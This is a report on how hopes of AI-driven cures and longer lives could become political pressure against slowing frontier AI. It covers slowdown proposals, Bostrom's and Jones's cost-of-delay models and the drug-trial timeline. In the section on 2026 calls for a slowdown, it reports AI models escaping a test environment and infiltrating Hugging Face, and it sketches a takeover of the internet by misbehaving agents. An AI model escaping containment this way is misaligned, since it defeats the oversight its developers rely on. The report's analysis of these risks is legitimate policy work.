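# Medical and longevity hopes as political pressure against slowing AI

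## What is promised, and what slowing AI would mean

The people who run the largest AI companies say that AI will cure major diseases, possibly within ten years, and some of them expect it to greatly lengthen human life. In 2026 several of the same people also said that AI is advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. These positions are in tension because an AI slowdown, meaning any deliberate measure that delays the most capable AI, might also delay the cures, and people whom those cures would have saved would die in the meantime. This is the cost-of-delay argument. If enough patients, voters or powerful people accept it, it could become a real obstacle to slowing AI for any reason.

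How big an obstacle medical and longevity hopes are to slowing AI depends on which diseases the promises cover, by what date, and on what conditions. It also depends on which of several very different measures is meant by "slowing AI".

### The promises

The most detailed version comes from Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That period starts when "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a model could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

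His argument is roughly that most progress in biology follows from a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that give researchers a new way to measure or alter living things. CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, is one. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. If they lacked insight rather than money or laboratory time, a very large number of very clever artificial researchers should make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He does not guess a hundred times, because some experiments depend on the results of others, and each takes time however clever the experimenter is.

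On this basis, Amodei predicts that medicine would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut both cancer deaths and new cancer cases by 95% or more, cure most genetic disease and most mental illness, and prevent Alzheimer's. The human lifespan would double, to about 150 years. At that point people might reach "escape velocity", with medicine adding years of life faster than they pass, and most of those alive today could live as long as they want. He says that biology may not allow this last step, that he used no rigorous method to make the predictions, and that they will almost certainly prove wrong in the details. Assuming an aggressive schedule for AI, he imagined all of this happening 7 to 12 years after he wrote, between 2031 and 2036.

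Some details of these promises matter for politics. For Alzheimer's, the promise is prevention. Damage already done may be very hard to reverse, so someone who already has the disease has much less to hope for than a healthy fifty-year-old. The essay puts heart disease, the world's leading cause of death, in a catch-all group for which it forecasts better treatment, not a cure.

Later versions are shorter and bolder. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic began marketing its shares ahead of its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of stock to the public. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in the video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". This version promises an end to heart disease rather than better treatment, and it omits the condition about powerful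 AI. Amodei may think that powerful AI is here or nearly here, in which case the dates are still consistent. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timeline impossible, and a number of doctors also objected.

Anthropic's seven co-founders are more careful in writing. Their letter to investors was published with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares. The letter lists more diseases, adding rare genetic diseases and the major infectious ones, but the founders write only that AI will speed up medicine, "potentially curing" them, and the passage gives no date. In *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, Turner (2026) quotes that passage as evidence that the company expects something far larger than help with code and paper summaries. He also quotes a more modest claim,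 that Anthropic has already used Claude to discover a molecular machine that might one day become a biotechnology tool, perhaps for gene editing.

Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In an April 2025 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he said that AI might help to end all disease, maybe within the next decade or so. His claim is broader than Amodei's and less definite about timing. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said at the White House in January 2025 that AI would cure diseases at an unprecedented rate, and mentioned cancer and heart disease. In a blog post that September, he wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, maybe AI could figure out how to cure cancer. Though heavily hedged, the statement invites readers to see a limit on data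 centers as a limit on cancer research.

### Better care, cures and longer lives

People often run together three promises that a slowdown would affect quite differently.

The improvements in care available now come from existing AI. Software helps radiologists read scans, and Constantin notes that Anthropic's founders write that their company's work can cut the time to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes". Slowing the next generation of models would leave these tools available, though they might improve more slowly.

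Cures for specific diseases are mostly still to come, and they give the argument against slowing AI most of its force. Each of these diseases has patients with a prognosis and a limited time to wait for a cure. Many also have an organisation that already knows how to lobby.

Much longer lives would benefit almost everyone, but few people think of themselves as patients waiting for a treatment for ageing. Old people have the most to lose from a few years' delay, because they might die just before the therapies arrive. Amodei made the promise of longer lives at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He argued that if biology would ordinarily take a century to double the human lifespan, and AI can fit a century of biology into five to ten years, then a doubling in that time is "not at all crazy".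 The argument depends heavily on the second assumption, that AI can speed up biology that much.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Narrow medical AI is built for one medical or biological task, such as reading scans or, in AlphaFold's case, predicting protein shapes. Most proposals to slow AI target frontier AI, so their supporters can offer an exemption for medical uses and say that patients lose nothing.

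Amodei treats AlphaFold as a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain", but expects the large acceleration to come from a "virtual biologist". This would be a frontier model that does everything a human scientist does, including planning and directing experiments. If he is right, exempting narrow tools from a slowdown would preserve only a small part of the medical benefit. If narrow tools can deliver most of that benefit, slowing frontier models would harm patients fairly little, and safety and cures would conflict much less than they appear to.

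### What people mean by a slowdown

The word covers delays of anything from two weeks to forever.

The most restrictive proposals are for a global ban or treaty. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted an international agreement that would cap the size of training runs and monitor AI chips. Both proposals would leave today's models in use, but neither has an end date, so any cure that needs superintelligence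 would be delayed indefinitely.

A pause is a halt for a limited time. The best-known proposal is the same institute's open letter of March 2023. It asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but they carried on.

Approval before release works much like drug licensing. A developer may build a model but has to show that it is safe before selling it. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked in September 2026 for a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. The US government had set up a voluntary security review a month earlier. The delay depends on how long the tests take and how often a model fails them, and it could be close to zero for a model that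 passes quickly.

In December 2025, more than 200 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centers, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for one too. The groups worried mostly about electricity, water and the climate. Sanders also wanted to give democracy time to catch up with AI. A moratorium is less selective than the other measures, because the same chips can run a drug-discovery program or a chatbot. It would be hard to exempt medical uses except by deciding who gets to use existing chips.

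### The call of September 2026

Until 2026 most demands for a slowdown came from outside the AI companies, but that changed over the summer. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work, and that Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automation of AI development. In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

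*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei's own call to slow AI, was published on September 12. It opens with a stronger medical promise than he made in 2024, that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", counted from now. He writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and that he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He then argues for going slower, for two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the building of the next AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun anyone's ability to control the result. The second is that the Hugging Face incident persuaded him that a more capable swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

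He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to bring in authoritarian ones. His "pacing" would slow progress without halting it. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. A year or two is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay to weigh against the cures.

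Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier AI, agreed within hours, and *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Hassabis did too. Critics included the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who said the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic, and President Trump, who said the next day that "very negative forces" were raising fears that would not come true and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Neither man mentioned the sick in these first replies, at least as reporters quoted them.

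The slowdown that Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, was small. He called for a law with five elements, including independent testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but said that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of its benefits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh also reports that Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. These commitments go somewhat beyond what Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read in the company's filing a month before, which was that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but other measures only if the whole industry did the same.

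The mathematician Olle Häggström wants a complete halt. After the first essay, he compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) corrects the 50 to 85. A two-week wait can also hardly deprive patients of many cures, so anyone who opposes it on their behalf is really objecting to what might follow.

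### From promise to pressure

For medical hopes to become political pressure against a slowdown, four things have to be true of the same people:

1. They believe the promise.
2. They believe that a slowdown would delay it.
3. They care enough to do something about it, given everything else they worry about.
4. They have the means to make politicians or companies listen.

The argument fails if any of its steps fails, and there are reasons to doubt the first. Amodei himself said in August 2026 that "AI will cure cancer" has become a cliché that most people find deceptive, and that the way to win over sceptics is to actually cure cancer (박, 2026, *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*). He also said that month that the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they have not delivered (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

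Even someone who expects AI to cure cancer may not accept the second link. They may think that narrow tools will be enough, or that a reckless race will end in a disaster that sets medicine back further than any pause would. Amodei comes close to the second view when he tells investors that the company which gets the risks right will earn "the license to operate that society trusts". People also differ in whether they care enough to act. A person with a fatal diagnosis and a person with a vague hope of living to 150 might give a pollster the same answer and then behave very differently.

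The last link separates public from elite resistance. Patients, families and voters need numbers or organisation to be heard, while executives, investors, officials and rich donors already have access to decision-makers. A few dozen people in the second group might provide enough resistance, whatever the public believes.

Their motives are harder to read, though, because a slowdown that delays cures also delays profits. In a January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered, Amodei called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization will struggle to restrain it, and by the prize he meant trillions of dollars a year. Anthropic has also bought biotech start-ups and begun to look for drugs itself, which experts told CBS News could open lucrative opportunities (*Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*, 2026). When an executive cites cancer patients in arguing against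 a regulation, we can't tell from the argument alone whether he is moved by the patients or the revenue. Amodei asked for the slowdown even though few people have promised more from AI in medicine, so believing in the cures does not necessarily mean opposing delay.

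## Formal models of the cost of delay

Several scholars have quantified the cost of delay. The most discussed attempt is by Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear that AI could end humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive if we care only about people alive today.

This is a version of the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. It gives no weight to someone who might be born in 2300, but only if humanity survives until then. Extinction is still terrible on this view because it kills eight billion people, but the loss of everyone who would have come after them doesn't make it worse. Bostrom has said that he would not endorse the view all things considered, but he studies it because it may be one part of a more plausible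 mixture of views. It is a sensible starting point for studying political pressure, since patients and voters mostly worry about themselves and people they know.

### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which people who fear AI often use. The operation may kill the patient. If he refuses it, his risk of dying on any particular day is small, but the risk accumulates, and he will probably be dead within months. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

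His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left (a global life expectancy of 73, minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded). With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's annual death risk at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk every year and never aged would live about another 1,400 years on average, since 1 divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

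(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

That result depends heavily on slowing ageing. Bostrom suggests that if ageing went on as before, superintelligence might add only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40. The threshold would then be 33%, or 67% if life after superintelligence were also twice as good.

The 97% figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew much of the criticism and is the least robust number in the paper. Replying to a reader under the forum version, Bostrom said he meant it only as the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising, not as an acceptable level. The figure also assumes that people value a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year. With a 3% annual discount rate, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, the 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 years under his formulas and the 40-year one about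 18, which lowers the threshold to about 44%.

### How long to wait

In practice the choice is usually between launching AI now and later. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year and calculates the launch date that maximises life expectancy.

Long delays are best only when the starting risk is very high and safety research is moderate to slow. If research is fast, the risk soon falls and a short delay is enough. If it is very slow, people die during the delay while safety barely improves. For most combinations in between, the best delay is less than ten years.

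Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Discounting the future mostly favours waiting, because the centuries that a success might bring count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. A better quality of life after launch favours hurrying. Bostrom also accounts for most people valuing extra years less the more they already have. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even though the average outcome is the same as not playing. Including this preference makes the best policy somewhat more cautious.

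The best wait changes a good deal as he adds these assumptions one on top of another:

| Assumptions | 20% starting risk, falling 10% a year | 50% starting risk, falling 10% a year | 50% starting risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Plus a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Plus life twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
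| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The right-hand column goes from zero to 29 years and back again depending on assumptions that reasonable people disagree about. Even with all of those assumptions applied, the best launch date in that column comes when superintelligence still has a 48% chance of killing everyone, compared with about 18% and 21% in the other two columns.

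A later model divides the wait into two stages, before and after superintelligence becomes technically possible. Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster in the second stage, because researchers can then study the real system. He supposes, for example, that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, then 25% a year for another year, and then much more slowly. With a 20% starting risk and a system that is ready now, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the system is five years away and society could speed up development, the best plan is to skip those five years and still pause for 1.3 years once the system is ready.

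This is the source of his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then pausing briefly before full deployment. If researchers can also test the system as they go, the best plan is to launch soon if the tests go well and wait longer if they don't, rather than to set a date in advance.

Bostrom's models therefore count against a permanent ban or an early pause, but hardly at all against a short pause close to launch. Amodei's proposed pause of a year or two is about the right length by this standard, but he wants it before models reach critical capabilities, a stage when Bostrom would generally rather speed up. Bostrom also warns that a pause could come too early and discredit the next one, move research into the military or to less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. His equations include none of these risks, and he says the analysis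 does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Who should be in a hurry

The basic timing model gives a simple rule for when waiting is worthwhile, and Bostrom has an equivalent formula. The worked examples that follow are this report's own calculations using his simple model and do not appear in his paper.

Let m be a person's annual death risk and p the risk that a launch now would kill everyone. Let r be the share by which p falls each year, and L the years of life a person can expect after a successful launch. Suppose we wait one more year. The chance of success rises by rp, which is worth rpL years of life, and we also live through the year itself. Against that, a person has a chance m of dying before the launch and losing the (1 − p)L years they could have expected from it. Waiting pays if rpL + 1 is greater than m(1 − p)L, or, dividing everything by L, if

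rp > m(1 − p) − 1/L.

Bostrom's average person has 40 years left, so the annual death risk, m, is 1/40. If r is 10% and L is 1,400, waiting is better for that person when the AI risk, p, is above about 19%. For a patient with a 50% annual death risk, waiting is better only when p is above about 83%. At an AI risk of 50%, the average person should want to wait and the patient should want to launch today, even if they agree about every fact.

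The same rule gives a threshold for anyone whose death risk we know:

| Person | Annual death risk | Waiting pays if AI risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old in a rich country | 0.07% | 0% |
| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 19% |
| Person of about 80 in a rich country | roughly 5% | 33% |
| Gravely ill patient | 50% | 83% |

If people followed their own interests as the model defines them, the old and the sick would resist a slowdown most, and healthy young people would hardly resist it at all. Bostrom reaches the same conclusion and adds the poor and the miserable to those who would resist most, because they have less to lose if things go wrong. Many moral theories give extra weight to the worst off, which also makes the best date for society earlier.

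Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is full at about seventy, which would make the old nearly indifferent to living longer and favour a longer delay. He does so partly because of a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Relatives and others who answered on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted the time.

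In a footnote, Bostrom worries that the people who control deployment may keep putting it off if they are always neither very old nor very sick. In the United States, the worry might instead be that powerful people will rush deployment because they are old. President Trump turned 80 in June 2026, and many senators and large political donors are well past 65.

The weakest part of the rule is its assumption of a constant death risk. In Bostrom's model, a person is as likely to die at 30 as at 70, so an average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year. That would be 205 million deaths in a world of about 8.2 billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. Most people have 40 years left because their risk of dying is low now and rises later. Using 0.75% in the rule lowers the threshold for waiting from 19% to about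 6%.

Assuming a constant risk therefore makes a short delay, which is mostly what is under serious discussion, look about three times as deadly as it is. For a very long delay, the assumption understates the deaths, because people who are 50 today would be 80 after a thirty-year wait.

The simple model also assumes that treatment arrives at launch, but drug trials usually take years, and a patient with a 50% annual death risk may not live to see the end of them. How much this matters depends on what the patient hopes for. For a patient hoping for an ordinary cure that would give them 20 more years, the threshold is 75% if the cure arrives at launch, nearly as high as before, but roughly 35% if it arrives five years later. The sickest people therefore have the strongest reason to resist a delay only if they expect cures to come quickly.

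Healthier people, on the other hand, need to believe in more radical life extension. If a success would give Bostrom's average person 60 more years instead of 1,400, their threshold would drop from 19% to about 7%. With an endless life, the threshold would rise only to 20%. Some readers complained that Bostrom chose the 1,400 arbitrarily, but the timing model's results depend heavily on whether AI slows ageing at all and little on whether the figure is 1,400 or a million.

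Nobody has measured r, the yearly rate at which the risk falls, though it matters as much as any other input. For Bostrom's average person, the threshold is about 69% if the risk falls by 1% a year and below 5% if it falls by 50% a year. People who agree about the danger and the cures may still disagree about a slowdown because they differ on whether safety researchers would use the time well.

### Growth against extinction

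In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies economic growth, asks when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop. In one version of his model, a planner who wants the best for everyone chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. In another, the risk comes only at the start, when AI either kills everyone or raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking.

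The largest acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner should accept up to a 33% chance of killing everyone. That assumption favors taking the risk because it lets wellbeing rise without limit. Economists often assume that extra income loses its value faster, so that a very rich person gains almost nothing from more of it. The largest acceptable risk then falls to about 2% or less.

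Longer life changes the result, because people who are too rich to gain much from buying more still value extra years. If AI also cuts death rates in half, the planner should accept a risk of about 25%, even on the cautious assumption about money. Jones reasons that it makes no difference to the person who dies whether cancer or AI was the cause, so the total risk of death is what matters. This holds even if the planner cares about the future as much as the present.

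Jones's result separates the medical promise of AI from the economic one. A cautious person who expects only wealth from AI should accept only a small risk, but the same person might accept more than ten times that risk in exchange for a large fall in mortality. If voters think at all like Jones's planner, promises of cures will weaken support for a slowdown much more than promises of growth will.

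Growiec and Prettner (2026) use similar tools in *The Economics of p(doom)* but reach more worrying conclusions. They ask how much extinction risk a planner should tolerate for faster growth, and how much the planner should pay to avoid it. They find that even a low risk justifies very large spending on safety. If no amount of spending can remove the risk, the planner may prefer not to build the technology. Their conclusion reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit, as in Jones's 33% case, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety. But the benefit they consider is growth, so their result applies less to someone who hopes to survive cancer.

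Small details can change the results of models like these. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post named after Jones's paper, extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had selected the best pause among nearby options instead of the best overall. Correcting the error made some pause worthwhile in cases where the original results had shown none to be.

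### A billion deaths

A simpler way to measure the harm of delay is to count deaths. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, has argued that delaying major medical discoveries by even a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today.

A billion deaths is too high an estimate for a ten-year delay. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes, including accidents, murder and war, which adds up to about 620 million in ten years. Deaths per year will rise somewhat as the world's population ages, but not by enough to bring the ten-year total to a billion.

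Even 620 million is an upper bound, because it assumes that AI would eventually have prevented all of those deaths. If a delay pushes back the whole schedule of medical progress, the number of deaths it causes is the length of the delay, times annual deaths, times the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent. For a one-year delay and a share of 10%, the result is about 6 million. That is still a very large number, and the error in a larger estimate is not a reason to dismiss it. But the share is a guess, and the calculation assumes that a year's delay in AI delays treatment by a full year. With a share of 100%, the same calculation implies that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would kill 2.4 million people, which hardly anyone believes.

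### Objections and replies

In 2003 Bostrom himself made the best-known argument on the other side. He calculated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades wastes almost nothing compared with extinction. If we count all the people who might one day live, cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He added that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance the risk of extinction against the danger of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. He works out this second case in the 2026 paper.

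In reply to the 2003 argument, Barnett says that an asteroid that wiped out all complex life would end everything of value, but an AI that replaced us might build a civilisation of its own, with happy minds in it. He thinks people who treat the two disasters alike are assuming that the human species has a special importance. Others answer that they do value humanity in particular and see nothing wrong with that. Even if Barnett is right, people alive now would still have reason to fear being killed.

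Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, raised a different objection. He compared the person-affecting view to a sociopath's outlook and argued that, under it, every earlier generation should have gambled the species on a slim hope of immortality. He also thinks that governments care about the future, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if the people already alive stayed happy. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on current citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and often leave large debts to later generations.

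Both are probably partly right, and another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested what a mix of the two implies. The reader rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%. Every launch date in the table became at least four years later. People who made this sacrifice could still expect to live about 1,000 years, so rejecting Bostrom's conclusion doesn't require exceptional altruism.

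Olle Häggström, the mathematician who wants a complete halt, was once strongly influenced by Bostrom. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) objects that Bostrom's paper covers people's wellbeing but mostly ignores what they want. He expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he calls Bostrom's silence about consent shockingly elitist. He also fears that politicians and executives, above all Amodei, will treat the paper as permission to go faster.

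Bostrom's disclaimer about policy does not satisfy Häggström, since Bostrom chose to publish this analysis and put off the one about future generations. Bostrom's defence, given to other critics, is that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a view without adopting it. He also says that a surgeon can explain the odds and leave the choice to the patient. But here a single operation would affect eight billion patients, so they could not each choose for themselves. A world vote would solve this for the majority, but a dying minority who lost it would have to wait without having agreed to. Amodei called for a slowdown a few months later, so if he read the paper, it did not have the effect Häggström feared, at least on his public statements.

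Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, pointed out that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom does discuss families. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Even if they cancel in the total, they still affect the politics, because they make the old more patient and the young more hasty, which shrinks the difference between age groups that the model predicts. Polls can show whether any difference remains. Concern for children who are not yet born counts only for caution, because those children have no wishes that could offset it.

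Another reader complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. This is a serious gap. Bostrom admits that such a breakthrough could make the best launch date much later. If we became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry less risk of death than waiting ten does now. He also models a sharp fall in death rates before launch. With a 50% starting risk and a system that is ready now, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 with a lower discount rate.

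But calculating the results for a lucky case doesn't show how likely that case is, and its probability is in effect zero in the main tables. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he takes as another reason to pause late. Supporters of a medical exemption could use the same reply, since every treatment that narrow medical AI delivers in the meantime weakens the argument for rushing.

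The last dispute is over whether a slowdown would harm people, as Barnett's side says, or only withhold a benefit, as its opponents say, since disease would cause the deaths. In the discussion under Bostrom's paper, one critic observed that nobody sues a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure. A supporter of acceleration answered that a man who holds a gun to a surgeon's head harms the patient if the patient dies, and that a government that stops AI companies by force is like the gunman. The critic conceded that death is a harm but still denied that the regulator was responsible for it. The wording matters because people demand more justification for a policy that does harm than for one that fails to prevent it.

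The gunman comparison fits a government that blocks a finished drug much better than one that delays a general-purpose model which might later help someone find a drug. Bostrom's supporters also need a distinction between killing people and allowing a process that leads to deaths. One reader noted that the simplest model gives the same score to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even when the numbers match. If that answer is good, defenders of a slowdown can similarly distinguish killing people from letting existing diseases go on for another year.

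## Whether slowing frontier AI would delay cures

Delaying a general-purpose model leads to more deaths only if the model would have brought treatments to patients sooner. Most drug development time is spent on tests in people, which AI has barely shortened so far. Yet people who oppose delay on these grounds usually assume that the model would speed up treatment, and often that delaying AI by a year delays medicine by a year.

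### From target to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target and refine it into a candidate fit for animal tests. Trials in people then run in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase 3 tests whether the benefit holds up in a much larger group. Finally, a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, decides whether to approve the drug.

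| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | 2.5–4 years | Varies | 9–18 months at one AI company |
| Animal tests | 1–2 years | About 60% | Little |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | More drugs pass |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | No clear change |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Too early to tell |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% | Little |

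The times and pass rates for human trials and review are averages for 2011 to 2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group. The animal-test figures are rougher and come from a blog post by the vendor AI Magicx, *How AI Is Compressing 10-Year Drug Discovery Timelines to 18 Months*. The usual time from target to candidate comes from *AI Meets IPF*, an article by researchers at Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI.

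Multiplying the last four pass rates shows that only about 8% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. The trials and review take about ten and a half years on average. People in the industry often quote a shorter total for the whole process, and Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease* gives 10 to 12 years. By either estimate, the laboratory search takes less time than the trials and review.

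The search for a drug candidate is the part of development that AI has clearly shortened. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that his company's record times for getting from nothing to a candidate are 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he added (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

AI also seems to produce safer molecules. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials* that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1. ProMarket's account of the same analysis puts the Phase 2 rate at about 40%, which is ordinary by the analysts' benchmark. The analysis covered only about two dozen molecules, and fewer had finished Phase 2. If AI raises the Phase 1 pass rate to 85% and changes nothing else in the table, the share of drugs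 that reach the market rises from 8% to about 13%. That would be a real gain, but Phase 2 is where most drugs fail, and AI has not yet been shown to pick the ones that work.

### The clinical record

Rentosertib has gone further in development than any other drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico identified the target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019. The company had a drug candidate roughly 18 months later, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, and then tested its safety in 78 healthy people.

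In a Phase 2 trial, described in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients in China one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and measured how much air each patient could blow out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a 2026 review, reports that this volume rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. Some patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium, though *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes these as rare.

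The result is encouraging because existing drugs only slow the decline. But each group had about 18 patients, the trial was designed mainly to test safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. Many drugs with Phase 2 results this good have later failed.

Insilico dosed the first Phase 3 patient on September 9, 2026. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites and treat each for 52 weeks. Proffitt gives its timetable, which runs for 48 months from the first patient to a hoped-for approval in September 2030:

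- 26 months to enrol everyone
- 12 months for the last patient to complete treatment
- 1 month to get initial results
- 3 months to submit the application
- 6 months for the regulator to decide

AI could plausibly speed up the search for patients. It could also help with the paperwork, but even if Claude can cut the writing of a trial report from months to minutes, as Anthropic claims, that saves at most 4 of the 48 months. AI can't shorten the year of treatment, because testing whether a drug protects the lungs for a year takes a year.

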